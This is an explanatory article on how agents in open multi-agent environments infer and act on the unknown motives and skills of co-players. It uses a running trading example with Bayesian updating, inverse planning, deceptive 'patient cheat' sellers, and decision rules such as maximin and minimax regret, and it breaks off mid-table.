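# Decision-making in open multi-agent environments with co-players of unknown motives

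## What does an agent in an open environment not know?

In a multi-agent environment, several decision-makers, or agents, act at once, and the results for each depend on what the others do. Agents may be people, robots or computer programs. Much of the theory deals with closed environments, where the same agents work on the same tasks throughout. In an open environment, the agents, their tasks or their capabilities can change during the interaction. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. The number of vehicles around it varies, some have human drivers, and the rest come from different manufacturers and drive in different styles.

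Decision-making in open environments is even harder when an agent does not know what the others want. The ego agent is the agent whose decisions are under study, and a co-player is any other agent, whether partner, rival or neither. A co-player's motive is what it is trying to bring about. Research on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with partners one has never trained with or agreed conventions with, mostly takes the motive as given. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists a common objective shared by all teammates among the field's defining assumptions. A footballer with a goal bonus in his contract may dribble when he should pass, but he still wants the team to win. Without that assumption, his teammates would also have to consider that a bad pass might be deliberate.

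### One deal with a stranger

Suppose the ego agent can buy goods from a seller it has never met, but has to pay in advance. It can trade or decline. If it trades, the seller can then honour the deal or cheat. The ego agent gets 0 if it declines, gains 2 if the seller honours the deal, and loses 3 if the seller cheats. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for an agent. The seller's payoffs are 1 for honouring the deal and 3 for cheating. In the table, the ego agent's payoff comes first.

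| | Seller honours | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent trades | 2, 1 | −3, 3 |
| Ego agent declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent may meet. In this game the ego agent's policy is a single number, its probability of trading. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given set of co-player policies. If the seller honours deals with probability q, trading earns on average

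2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

which is positive only when q is above 0.6. So the best response is to trade above 0.6 and decline below it, and at exactly 0.6 trade breaks even. The threshold is higher than one half because being cheated costs more than an honest deal brings in.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others. No equilibrium with this seller includes any trade, because if the ego agent traded even occasionally, the seller's best response would be to cheat, and the ego agent's best response to that would be to decline. If the seller instead wanted repeat custom, so that it earned 3 by honouring the deal and only 1 by cheating, there would be an equilibrium in which the ego agent trades and the seller is honest. There would also be one in which the ego agent refuses to trade and the seller would cheat if given an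 order, since a seller that never gets an order loses nothing by intending to cheat.

The ego agent has the same payoffs in both versions and cannot tell before the deal which one it is in. This is one reason equilibrium is of limited use here. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives other reasons. Equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players, which is hard to justify for strangers, and it prescribes behaviour for every agent when the designer controls only one. When there are several equilibria, an agent may reach one and still earn little.

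A cautious agent can aim for its security level, or maximin value, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. An ego agent that trades with probability p could lose 3p on average to a seller that always cheats, so its best guarantee is 0, which it gets by never trading. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the security level, so trading with probability p has an exploitability of 3p. Never trading has an exploitability of 0, but it also earns 0 from a perfectly honest seller. To earn more, the ego agent has to accept some risk, and how much is sensible depends on who the seller is.

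### Many deals, partly out of sight

Real interactions run over many steps, and early events change what is possible later. The stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, models this. At each step, the world is in some state, and all the agents choose actions at the same time. The state and the actions together determine each agent's payoff and the probabilities of the next states. An agent tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs over time, usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

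In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives only an observation, which may reveal little of the state. Patino, Redder and colleagues (2025), in *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025*, used this model for three test environments. In their network-defence game, a defender sees the condition of the machines only if it uses a turn to monitor them instead of repairing them. Similarly, a buyer can't see the seller's stock and finances, which are part of the state. It sees only a price and, some days later, whether a parcel arrives. The buyer's policy therefore has to rely on the history of its observations and actions.

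### Four unknowns about a co-player

Suppose a buyer's parcel never arrives. The seller may have had a bad motive and never intended to send it, or it may have intended to send it but lacked the skill to do so. Perhaps the buyer is wrong about the seller's identity, because a different seller used this name last week and earned the good record. Or the seller may be adapting to the buyer, having learned that this buyer pays without complaint, and is finding out how much it can get away with.

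The same evidence calls for a different response in each case. A simpler order might help if the seller is willing but clumsy, but not if the seller is a thief. If the record belongs to someone else, the buyer should go back to treating the seller as a stranger. If the seller is adapting, the buyer's own conduct is part of the cause, and the buyer may need to change it.

Motive and skill are easy to confuse because an agent can infer both only from what a co-player does. But an enemy may be too incompetent to do harm, and a friend may do damage through incompetence. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a co-player is learning. Mirsky and colleagues separate teammates that learn during the interaction from teammates whose policies stay fixed, but a fixed policy can still respond to the ego agent. In flocking, for example, each animal or robot follows its neighbours by an unchanging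 rule, and one member can steer the group by moving. The distinction matters because observations of a learner go out of date, while what the ego agent has found out about a fixed rule stays true.

### Three kinds of openness

These unknowns would exist even if the same two agents dealt with each other forever. Openness adds change from outside, which Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) divide into three kinds in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*.

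Agent openness means that the set of agents changes, as when a firefighting robot runs out of suppressant and leaves to refill. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) separates turnover, where agents join or leave for good, from absence, where an agent leaves and comes back. The distinction matters for record-keeping, because a record of an absent agent may be useful again. An agent also has to work out whether its peers are present before it can predict what they will do, as *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out.

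Task openness means that tasks appear and disappear, as when a new passenger requests a ride while the drivers are already busy. Such an event changes the game itself. In the notation of *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), a new fire x expands each firefighter's set of actions from A to A ∪ {suppress(x)}. When a firefighter departs, the game loses a player and that player's payoffs. A policy trained for a fixed list of actions and a fixed number of agents cannot represent either event.

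Frame openness means that an agent stays in the environment but changes internally. For example, a firefighter whose equipment wears out can no longer reach the fires it could reach before. Eck and colleagues called this "type openness", a name best avoided here because "type" has another meaning in game theory. OASYS, the research project behind much of this work, describes frame openness on its web page as a change in capabilities, such as an office worker's promotion or damage to a robot. Saleh Abadi and Soh also include changes in preferences and goals.

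The wider reading of openness, which includes changes in the agents themselves (frame openness), is the one that matters for motives, since a supplier that was honest last month may have a new owner. It has had less attention, and Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues leave it to future work. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) does include a test of frame openness, but it varies the firefighters' suppressant capacity and range rather than their motives. Benchmarks for agents built on language models mostly lack even agent openness. The security review *SoK* (2026) found fixed membership in 42 of the 44 works it covered. The other two let new agents start up during a run, but under a single administrator.

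### Hidden types in a changing population

To plan against unknown co-players, the ego agent needs a way to represent what it does not know. The usual method comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in 1967 to represent a player's private information as its type. Here, a type is a hypothesis about a co-player, including its motive and skill, that determines how the co-player behaves.

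Albrecht and colleagues combine Harsanyi's types with Shapley's changing states in the stochastic Bayesian game. Each step goes as follows.

1. A probability distribution assigns a type to every player, and each player learns only its own.
2. Each player looks at the history so far and picks an action with the probabilities that its type dictates.
3. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the state, the combined actions and its own type, and the game moves at random to a next state.

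A player's type determines both its payoffs, which represent its motive, and the rule by which it chooses actions. Albrecht and colleagues treat a type as a black-box program that takes in the history and returns a probability for each action. Because the program may use the whole history, a type can also describe a co-player that learns in a fixed way. Types may stay the same throughout the game or be drawn again from the distribution at each step. In experiments with people, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed redrawing because a person might switch between several simple ways of playing.

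Harsanyi assumed that all players know the possible types and how likely each one is. This assumption was controversial at the time and is plainly false when the players are strangers. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) therefore gives the agent a list of types that its user wrote, which may not include the true ones. The agent then uses Bayesian updating to shift its belief towards the types that best predicted the observed actions.

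The number of players in this game is still constant. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues removed that restriction with the open stochastic Bayesian game, on which they also built a learning method, graph-based policy learning. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the fuller definition. Write s for the state, θ for the list of agents now present with the type of each, and a for the list of their actions. At the start, a random draw settles the first state, the first set of agents and their types. At every step after that the co-players who are present act according to their types, and the ego agent acts on the history without seeing those types. It receives a reward R(s, a), and the transition function

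P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each possible next state s′ and next list θ′. Because θ′ records who is present as well as what they are like, a single draw decides how the world has changed, who has left, who has arrived, and the type of everyone now there. The best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The average runs over the types that the history leaves plausible, the actions those types would take, and the arrivals and departures still to come.

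In the 2021 version of this definition, P did not depend on the current types, although Rahman, Höpner and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps its type from arrival to departure. The later version makes the current types, θ, an input to P, so a type can carry over from one step to the next. Only the ego agent has a reward function in the open game. A co-player's motive is represented only as part of whatever produces its behaviour, so the model does not distinguish between two co-players who want different things but always act alike. Identity is also known, because every action is labelled with the agent that took it. A cheat who returned under a new name would count as a new agent.

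The trading game fits this frame because sellers enter and leave a market, and each has one of three types. The last column of the table shows the ego agent's average payoff from one trade, 5q − 3.

| Type of seller | Chance q of honouring the deal | Average payoff from trading |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hostile | 0.1 | −2.5 |

Only the reliable type exceeds the break-even chance of 0.6. An ego agent that considers the three types equally likely faces an overall chance of 0.5 and would lose half a point per deal on average, so it should decline a single deal. If it could rule out the erratic type, it would still need to be more than 62.5 per cent sure that the seller was reliable and not hostile. An erratic seller might be honest but incompetent, or might be cheating only some of the time. This difference doesn't matter for a single deal, because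 the expected payoff depends only on q, but it does matter when more deals will follow and the ego agent's behaviour can affect what the seller does next.

### Counterparty opacity

Companies have begun to face a version of this problem with agents built on large language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it counterparty opacity in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. An organisation's agent meets another party's agent, and nobody can establish the other agent's identity, capability, conventions or intent in advance. No authority vouches for it either. Inside one company, or on a platform whose rules bind every participant, somebody can vouch for the other agent. On the open internet, the organisation may not know whom the other agent works for, or even whether it is an AI. No one there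 has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so an agent that cheats can return under a new identifier.

It is less clear how common such meetings are. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that most outward-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits, and that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The pressure was coming from consumers, whose own agents had started using companies' services. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, could check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems without a list of approved counterparties. In the same month, Mastercard launched a payment service in Australia that lets merchants recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. The merchant learns more about the buyer's identity but nothing about its motives.

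Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any counterparty in an open environment may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. In the trading game, following this advice literally would mean playing for the security level and never buying. Their practical proposals are milder, and include restricting what an agent can do and capping its exposure to any one counterparty. These limits reduce the damage without requiring a better guess about the seller. If being cheated lost the buyer 1 instead of 3, and an honoured deal still gained 2, trade would break even at a one-in-three chance of honesty. The erratic type would then be worth dealing with, though the hostile type still would not.

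## How can an agent infer another's motives from its behaviour?

A buyer that caps its exposure limits its losses to a dishonest seller, but also its gains from an honest one. To do better, the buyer has to work out which kind of seller it faces, and often the only evidence is what the seller has done so far.

### Updating a belief about types

Bayesian updating starts with a prior probability for each type on the ego agent's list, which is its belief before it has seen anything. When the co-player acts, the ego agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a co-player of that type would have acted that way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a whole history of actions,

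P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × P(actions | type),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is the posterior.

Suppose the buyer in the trading game knows the market and thinks that 60% of sellers are reliable, 30% erratic and 10% hostile. A new seller then cheats the buyer in their first deal.

| Type of seller | Prior | Chance of a cheat | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
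| Reliable | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Erratic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Before the deal, the buyer put the chance of honest treatment at 0.7, so a trade was worth 5 × 0.7 − 3 = +0.5 on average. The cheat lowered that chance to 0.46 and the value of the next trade to −0.7. One honoured deal would then raise the value to about +0.15, but the buyer can't observe one if it has stopped trading.

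The buyer should average the trade's value over all the seller types it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, rather than act only on the likeliest type. If it thought a seller was 50% likely to be reliable, 10% erratic and 40% hostile, the trade would be worth +1.5 with a reliable seller but −0.3 on average.

If the post loses one parcel in ten, a missing parcel is weaker evidence than knowing that the sender cheated, so the probability of the reliable type falls to 0.31 instead of 0.20. In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023) built an agent that never sees its teammates' actions. It scores each combination of team and task by how well it predicts the agent's own observations, summing over the actions the teammates might have taken. In 70 problems from 11 domains, the agent could help teams it had not met, provided its library of models covered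 them.

With a short list, this kind of inference can be fast. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, gave an agent ten candidate types, including the true one, in 78 simple two-player games. The agent often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. The prior still affected its long-run earnings, because different priors led to different opening moves and the other player adapted to those. (A list that omits the true type is a harder case, which a later section takes up.)

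Albrecht and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions eventually become correct if the co-player's true type is on the list, has a positive prior and never changes. But the agent can predict correctly without learning the type. In one of their examples, a co-player cooperates for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the co-player turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An agent that always cooperates will predict this co-player perfectly but never learn its type.

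Multiplying likelihoods can fail when a co-player switches types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the co-player changes between them. Once it has played both actions, both types have a probability of zero. Adding the likelihoods fixes this case but causes errors in others. If the two candidates are a type that always plays A and a type that plays A half the time, a co-player that always plays A is given only a two-thirds probability of being the first type, however long the game lasts.

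### From actions back to goals

The three seller types specify only how often a seller cheats, not why. To infer a motive, an agent can use inverse planning, in which it works backwards from a co-player's actions to the goal they were chosen to achieve, assuming that the co-player acts approximately rationally. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used this idea in 2009 to explain how people infer one another's goals.

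The usual formula for the likelihood is the softmax, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q_g(s, a) measures how good action a is for an agent with goal g. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, it is the negative of the cost of reaching the goal by way of that action. The number β stands for how rational the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action.

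In the trading game, one seller wants a quick profit and gains 2 more by cheating, while the other wants repeat custom and gains 2 more by honouring the deal. With β = 1, the first cheats with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If the buyer thinks it is equally likely to be facing either seller, one cheat makes the buyer 88% sure that the seller wants a quick profit. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, so the same cheat makes the buyer only 60% sure. How strongly a cheat indicates the seller's motive therefore depends on how competent the buyer thinks sellers are.

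Someone also has to decide what the model of the co-player should contain, such as whether to include its beliefs as well as its goals. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step by proposing a model, adjusting it repeatedly and then running inverse planning on it.

### Skill or motive?

For a seller with two options, the softmax simplifies to

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where q is the chance that it honours the deal and d is how much more it gets from honouring than from cheating. Only the product βd affects behaviour. A seller with d = 2 and β = 0.2 has a strong motive to be honest but is clumsy. One with d = 0.4 and β = 1 is more capable but has less reason to be honest. Both honour 60% of their deals, so no number of such deals would tell them apart. A simpler order might, if it made the clumsy seller more reliable, but then the buyer has to assume that the new order changed the seller's competence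 and not its motive.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A seller that always cheats could want to cheat and be good at it, or it could want to deal honestly but always do the opposite of what would serve that aim. Watching the seller in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because its planner may work against its aims in those too.

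Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way. An observer therefore needs some assumption about the agent's competence that it can't get from the behaviour alone.

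People do make assumptions about one another's competence, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their judgements often agree.

Assumptions about how an agent's motives produce its behaviour will still be partly wrong. Most methods treat mistakes as random noise, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to evidence that people depart systematically from the standard models, for example in how they discount the future and respond to risk. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes beyond random noise by allowing an agent to confuse its goal with a similar one, plan badly or carry out an action it did not plan. A buyer using such a model could treat the wrong item in a parcel as a mix-up and not as evidence of bad intent. Even a correct model of the link between motive and behaviour typically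 leaves several reward functions that fit equally well.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) focuses on inferring a partner's skills. Each hypothesis is a set of actions that the partner can carry out. The observer scores a hypothesis by how well it predicts both the partner's actions and the response of a second agent working alongside the partner. For example, if the partner's colleague always takes the heavy end of a table, that is evidence about the partner's strength.

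### Self-interest, goodwill and ill will

A seller that undercuts a rival may want the sale, or it may want the rival to fail. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent the difference with a single number. If r is what an agent wants for itself, its full reward is

R = r + λ × (average r of the others in its group).

A purely selfish agent has λ = 0. An agent with λ = 1 values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and one with λ = −1 values harming them as much as helping itself.

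An observer usually can't determine λ from behaviour in one group, because a change in what the agents want for themselves can affect behaviour in the same way as a change in λ. But an explanation that fits one group may fail in another. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can recover every λ exactly. Adding one agent to the original group can make enough different groups possible.

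They then tested this on simulated agents in random three-player games, using an error scale on which random guessing scores 1. Their best method estimated λ with an error of 0.024 from 200 recordings spread over four groups, compared with 0.352 from 200 recordings of a single group. A second method did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), so the benefit of recording several groups depends on the method. In a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, seeing every pair at work instead of only one pair cut the best method's error from 0.076 to 0.008.

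These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the simulated agents were close to rational and the methods relied on that. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know what the others want for themselves, which strangers don't. They further assume that each agent has the same λ towards everyone, which isn't true of a shop that is honest with locals but cheats tourists.

Once an agent has estimated what its partners want, it can act on the estimate. In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents in advance to pursue many possible rewards. At run time, an agent compares its partners' behaviour with examples from agents whose rewards it knows, estimates the partners' reward and switches to the matching policy. They found that guaranteeing the best policy requires an estimate that is right on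 average, and that the single most likely reward is not enough. On one map of the combat game StarCraft, with 11 sets of partners, their agents earned an average of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, which always played aggressively.

An agent that adopts whatever reward it infers from a partner's behaviour would help a hostile co-player as efficiently as a friendly one, so this approach works as intended only if the partners deserve help.

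### Reasoning about a co-player that reasons back

The co-player may also be observing the ego agent and drawing its own conclusions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (2005) deals with this case. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that can't see the whole state and keeps a probability distribution over possible states. In the interactive version, the distribution also covers models of the other agents, including their beliefs, which may include beliefs about the ego agent, and so on. To make the problem solvable, the designer cuts off this regress at some fixed level.

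In the trading game, a level-0 seller ignores the buyer's reasoning and cheats whenever it would profit. A level-1 buyer expects such sellers and takes an honoured deal as strong evidence of honesty. A level-2 seller foresees this and honours the first deal to attract a bigger one. A level-3 buyer knows that some sellers do this, so it treats an honoured first deal as weaker evidence of honesty.

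The computation required grows quickly with each level of nested beliefs. With ten candidate models at each level, three levels of nesting lead to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models at the bottom. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the interactive POMDP grows exponentially with the number of possible teammates, whereas their own method, which doesn't model what teammates believe about the agent, grows linearly. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation, even without nested beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* pairs type inference with a planner that averages each action's long-run payoff over the types, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Extra levels of nesting are worth the computation only if co-players reason that deeply.

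### Compressing a partner's history into a vector

Neural networks can model other agents without a predefined set of types. In LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht published in 2021, an encoder compresses the ego agent's own observations and actions into a short vector of numbers. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from that vector, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict them. The ego agent's policy takes the vector as an extra input. The decoder isn't needed after training, so the agent can then act without seeing its co-players' observations or actions.

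MeLIBA, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in the same year, is closer to the Bayesian approach. Its encoder produces an approximate posterior, so the policy receives a measure of uncertainty along with a best guess. It also separates lasting features of a co-player from its current state of mind, and its decoder predicts the co-player's future actions. In both systems, however, the vector encodes whatever helps prediction and doesn't represent motive and skill separately.

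Sometimes the decoder may be unnecessary. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The agents had a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and were rewarded only for cooking. Their partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents couldn't observe these speeds directly, but they could choose which of the two jobs their partner did.

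The researchers then used a simple linear classifier to try to read the partners' speeds from the agents' memory. At the start of an episode the classifier did no better than chance, but it improved as the agent watched its partner work. When the agent had no control over the partner's job, its memory held much less about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. When a partner who was fast at one job was replaced mid-episode by one who was fast at the other, agents with control reassigned the work and output recovered.

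In a separate experiment, the agents saw only their own square of the kitchen and never the partner. Agents trained with varied partners still averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

Both cooks in these games wanted the same thing, so the agents learned about skill rather than motive. The result suggests that an agent will learn about motive only if that knowledge affects what it should do. An agent that has met only friendly partners would have little reason to represent hostility, though Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test this.

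### When is cooperation worthwhile?

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) gives agents a reason to care what their partners want. In one of its two games, cooperative reaching, two agents move around a grid with a goal tile in each corner and one in the centre. A corner gives a reward only if both agents go there, and that reward is 1 for some agents and 0 for others. An agent that goes to the centre alone gets 0.2. Agents can't leave a goal tile after reaching it, so going to a corner worth 1 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other agent will come too is above about 0.2.

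The second game, level-based foraging, has apples, oranges and plums, and some fruit takes two agents to pick. In both games, the partner may share all, some or none of the ego agent's goals. The ego agent also sees a noisy cue to what the partner wants.

The proposed method, GRILL, learns in two stages. It first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recordings of other agents, since picking an apple takes the same movements whoever wants it. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose with a given partner. Each method was trained 20 times, and every resulting agent was tested for 1,000 episodes in each of the three situations.

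In cooperative reaching, all the methods did well when the agents shared at least some goals and much worse when they shared none. With no shared goals, a general-purpose learning method chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time and otherwise waited in a corner for a partner that had no reason to join it. In foraging, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time in all three situations and earned clearly more than the other methods. It still cooperated too little when goals overlapped, slightly less than the other methods did.

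A variant called GRILL-M adds a module much like LIAM's that learns to predict the partner's actions. In foraging, its advantage over plain GRILL depended on how informative the cue was.

| Cue to the partner's goals | Extra earnings from modelling the partner |
|---|---|
| Clear (noise variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Very noisy (variance 1.0) | 95.2% |
| None | 142.6% |

Inferring motives from behaviour was thus most valuable when there was no easier way to learn them. However, an agent that misjudged its partner in these games lost only time, and the cue was noisy but never deliberately false.

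### The patient cheat

All these methods work only if different types behave differently while the ego agent is watching. A co-player that understands this can choose its actions for the impression they make. A dishonest seller, for example, can act in ways that make it look honest. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies the same idea to animated characters, planning their movements according to what an audience will infer from them.

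Suppose that the 60% of sellers who seem reliable include some patient cheats, so that 36% of all sellers are reliable and 24% are patient cheats. Patient cheats honour small deals 90% of the time, as reliable sellers do, but always cheat on a deal 100 times larger. Because both types are equally likely to honour a small deal, small deals leave the ratio between them at three to two. After ten honoured small deals, the buyer can practically rule out the erratic and hostile types. The probability that the seller is reliable has then risen from 36% to about 60%, but the probability that it is a patient cheat has also risen, from 24% to about 40%.

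Another small deal is still worth about +1.5. In the large deal, the chance that the seller will deal honestly is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the average payoff is 100 × (5 × 0.54 − 3) = −30. A buyer whose list includes no patient cheats would expect about +150. A seller that wants a quick profit also loses little by disguising itself, since it gives up 20 in gains by honouring ten small deals and makes 300 by cheating on the large one.

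An agent's motives can be hard to infer even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that even when an agent is competent and understands its current environment, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new one. In their example, an observer knows everything about how a medical AI's treatments have worked, but the patients then start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models that fit all the earlier data but would lead it to choose opposite treatments, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Prediction is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data. For the buyer, a record of small deals is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

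One remedy is to vary the stakes. Suppose the buyer tries a deal ten times the usual size, large enough that a patient cheat would break it. The buyer loses 3 on average on this test, because the chance of honest treatment is again 0.54. But if the seller honours the deal, the buyer can be almost certain that the seller is reliable, and the large deal is then worth +150.

The test works only if the cheat thinks it has little more to gain by waiting. Cheating on the medium deal earns the seller 20 more than honouring it but gives up the chance of 300 later, so the seller will cheat only if it thinks the chance of that is below one in fifteen. With a test deal 50 times the usual size, it would cheat at any chance below one in three. The larger test is therefore more likely to expose a patient cheat, but it also puts more of the buyer's money at risk, costing 15 on average and 150 if the seller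 cheats.

The buyer can also ask for a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence developed for job markets in 1973. A deposit that the seller forfeits if it cheats can separate honest sellers from cheats, whereas a promise can't, because both can make one equally easily. Cheating on the large deal earns the seller 200 more than honouring it, so any deposit above 200 removes the temptation. The deposit requires a third party that can hold the money and judge what happened. It also penalises honest mistakes, since a reliable seller that fails one time in ten would lose an average of 20 per large deal.

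If there is no such third party, the seller could pay a non-refundable fee before trading. The fee has to be more than 300 to deter a cheat that expects to make 300 and disappear. An honest seller earning 100 per large deal would need more than three large deals to recover the fee, so it would also keep out honest sellers who expected less business than that.

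## How should an agent act while it is unsure whom it faces?

Test deals and deposits help a buyer find out what a seller is like, but the buyer is still unsure when it has to decide whether to trade. There are several rules for making such decisions, and they can lead to different choices given the same evidence.

### One deal, three rules

A buyer that maximises expected value averages a deal's payoff over the three types of seller (+1.5 for reliable, −0.5 for erratic and −2.5 for hostile) and trades if the result is positive. In the earlier market of 60% reliable, 30% erratic and 10% hostile sellers, a deal is worth +0.50, so the buyer trades. In a worse market, with 40% reliable, 30% erratic and 30% hostile, it is worth −0.30, so the buyer declines.

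This rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the erratic and hostile types are equally likely, trade breaks even when half of all sellers are reliable. A buyer that doesn't know whether the true share of reliable sellers is 45% or 55% therefore can't tell whether to trade.

A buyer who follows the maximin rule aims for the security level and ignores the probabilities. It never trades while a hostile seller is possible, even when it is 99% sure that the seller is reliable, or even after a thousand honest deals with that seller.

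The minimax regret rule counts missed gains as well as losses. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns against a type and what the best response to that type would earn. A buyer that trades with probability p has a regret of 1.5(1 − p) with a reliable seller, 0.5p with an erratic one and 2.5p with a hostile one. The largest of these is smallest when 1.5(1 − p) = 2.5p, which gives p = 0.375 and a worst-case regret of 0.94, compared with 1.5 for never trading and 2.5 for always trading.

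| Rule | Chance of trading, better market | Average payoff | Chance of trading, worse market | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.375 | +0.19 | 0.375 | −0.11 |

Minimax regret also ignores how common each type is, so it trades equally often in both markets. Its chance of trading depends on which extreme types are on the list. Adding a perfectly honest seller raises that chance to 0.44, even if only one seller in a million is perfectly honest.

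Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents under each of these rules. One test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows how the agents did with new partners similar to these.

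| Rule used in training | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with all partners equally likely | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Maximin | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

The maximin agent mostly defected. Its worst possible partner was the one that always defects, so training came to focus only on that partner, and the agent never learned how to play with one willing to cooperate. Two copies of an agent that always defects earn 3 each over three rounds, when they could have earned 12.

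In a cooking game, however, maximin did best. It averaged 196 points with unseen partners, compared with 172 for minimax regret and 151 for expected value. Villin and colleagues had chosen preferences that would make the partners cooperate, so an agent preparing for the worst partner still learned to cook with someone. The maximin agent also averaged more with the training partners (267 against 210 for expected value), although the expected-value agent was supposed to maximise that average. Concentrating on difficult partners seems to have made training more effective, so the rule itself probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

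*ROTATE* (2025) recommends minimising worst-case regret when the distribution of future teammates is unknown, though it considers only competent teammates. That restriction makes sense for teamwork, but it would leave out much of the problem a buyer faces when dealing with strangers.

### Paying to find out

So far the buyer has treated each deal as its last. Suppose the buyer is in the worse market and could make two deals with the same seller.

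| Plan | Reliable | Erratic | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade twice regardless | +3.00 | −1.00 | −5.00 | −0.60 |
| Trade once, and again only if the seller was honest | +2.85 | −0.75 | −2.75 | +0.09 |

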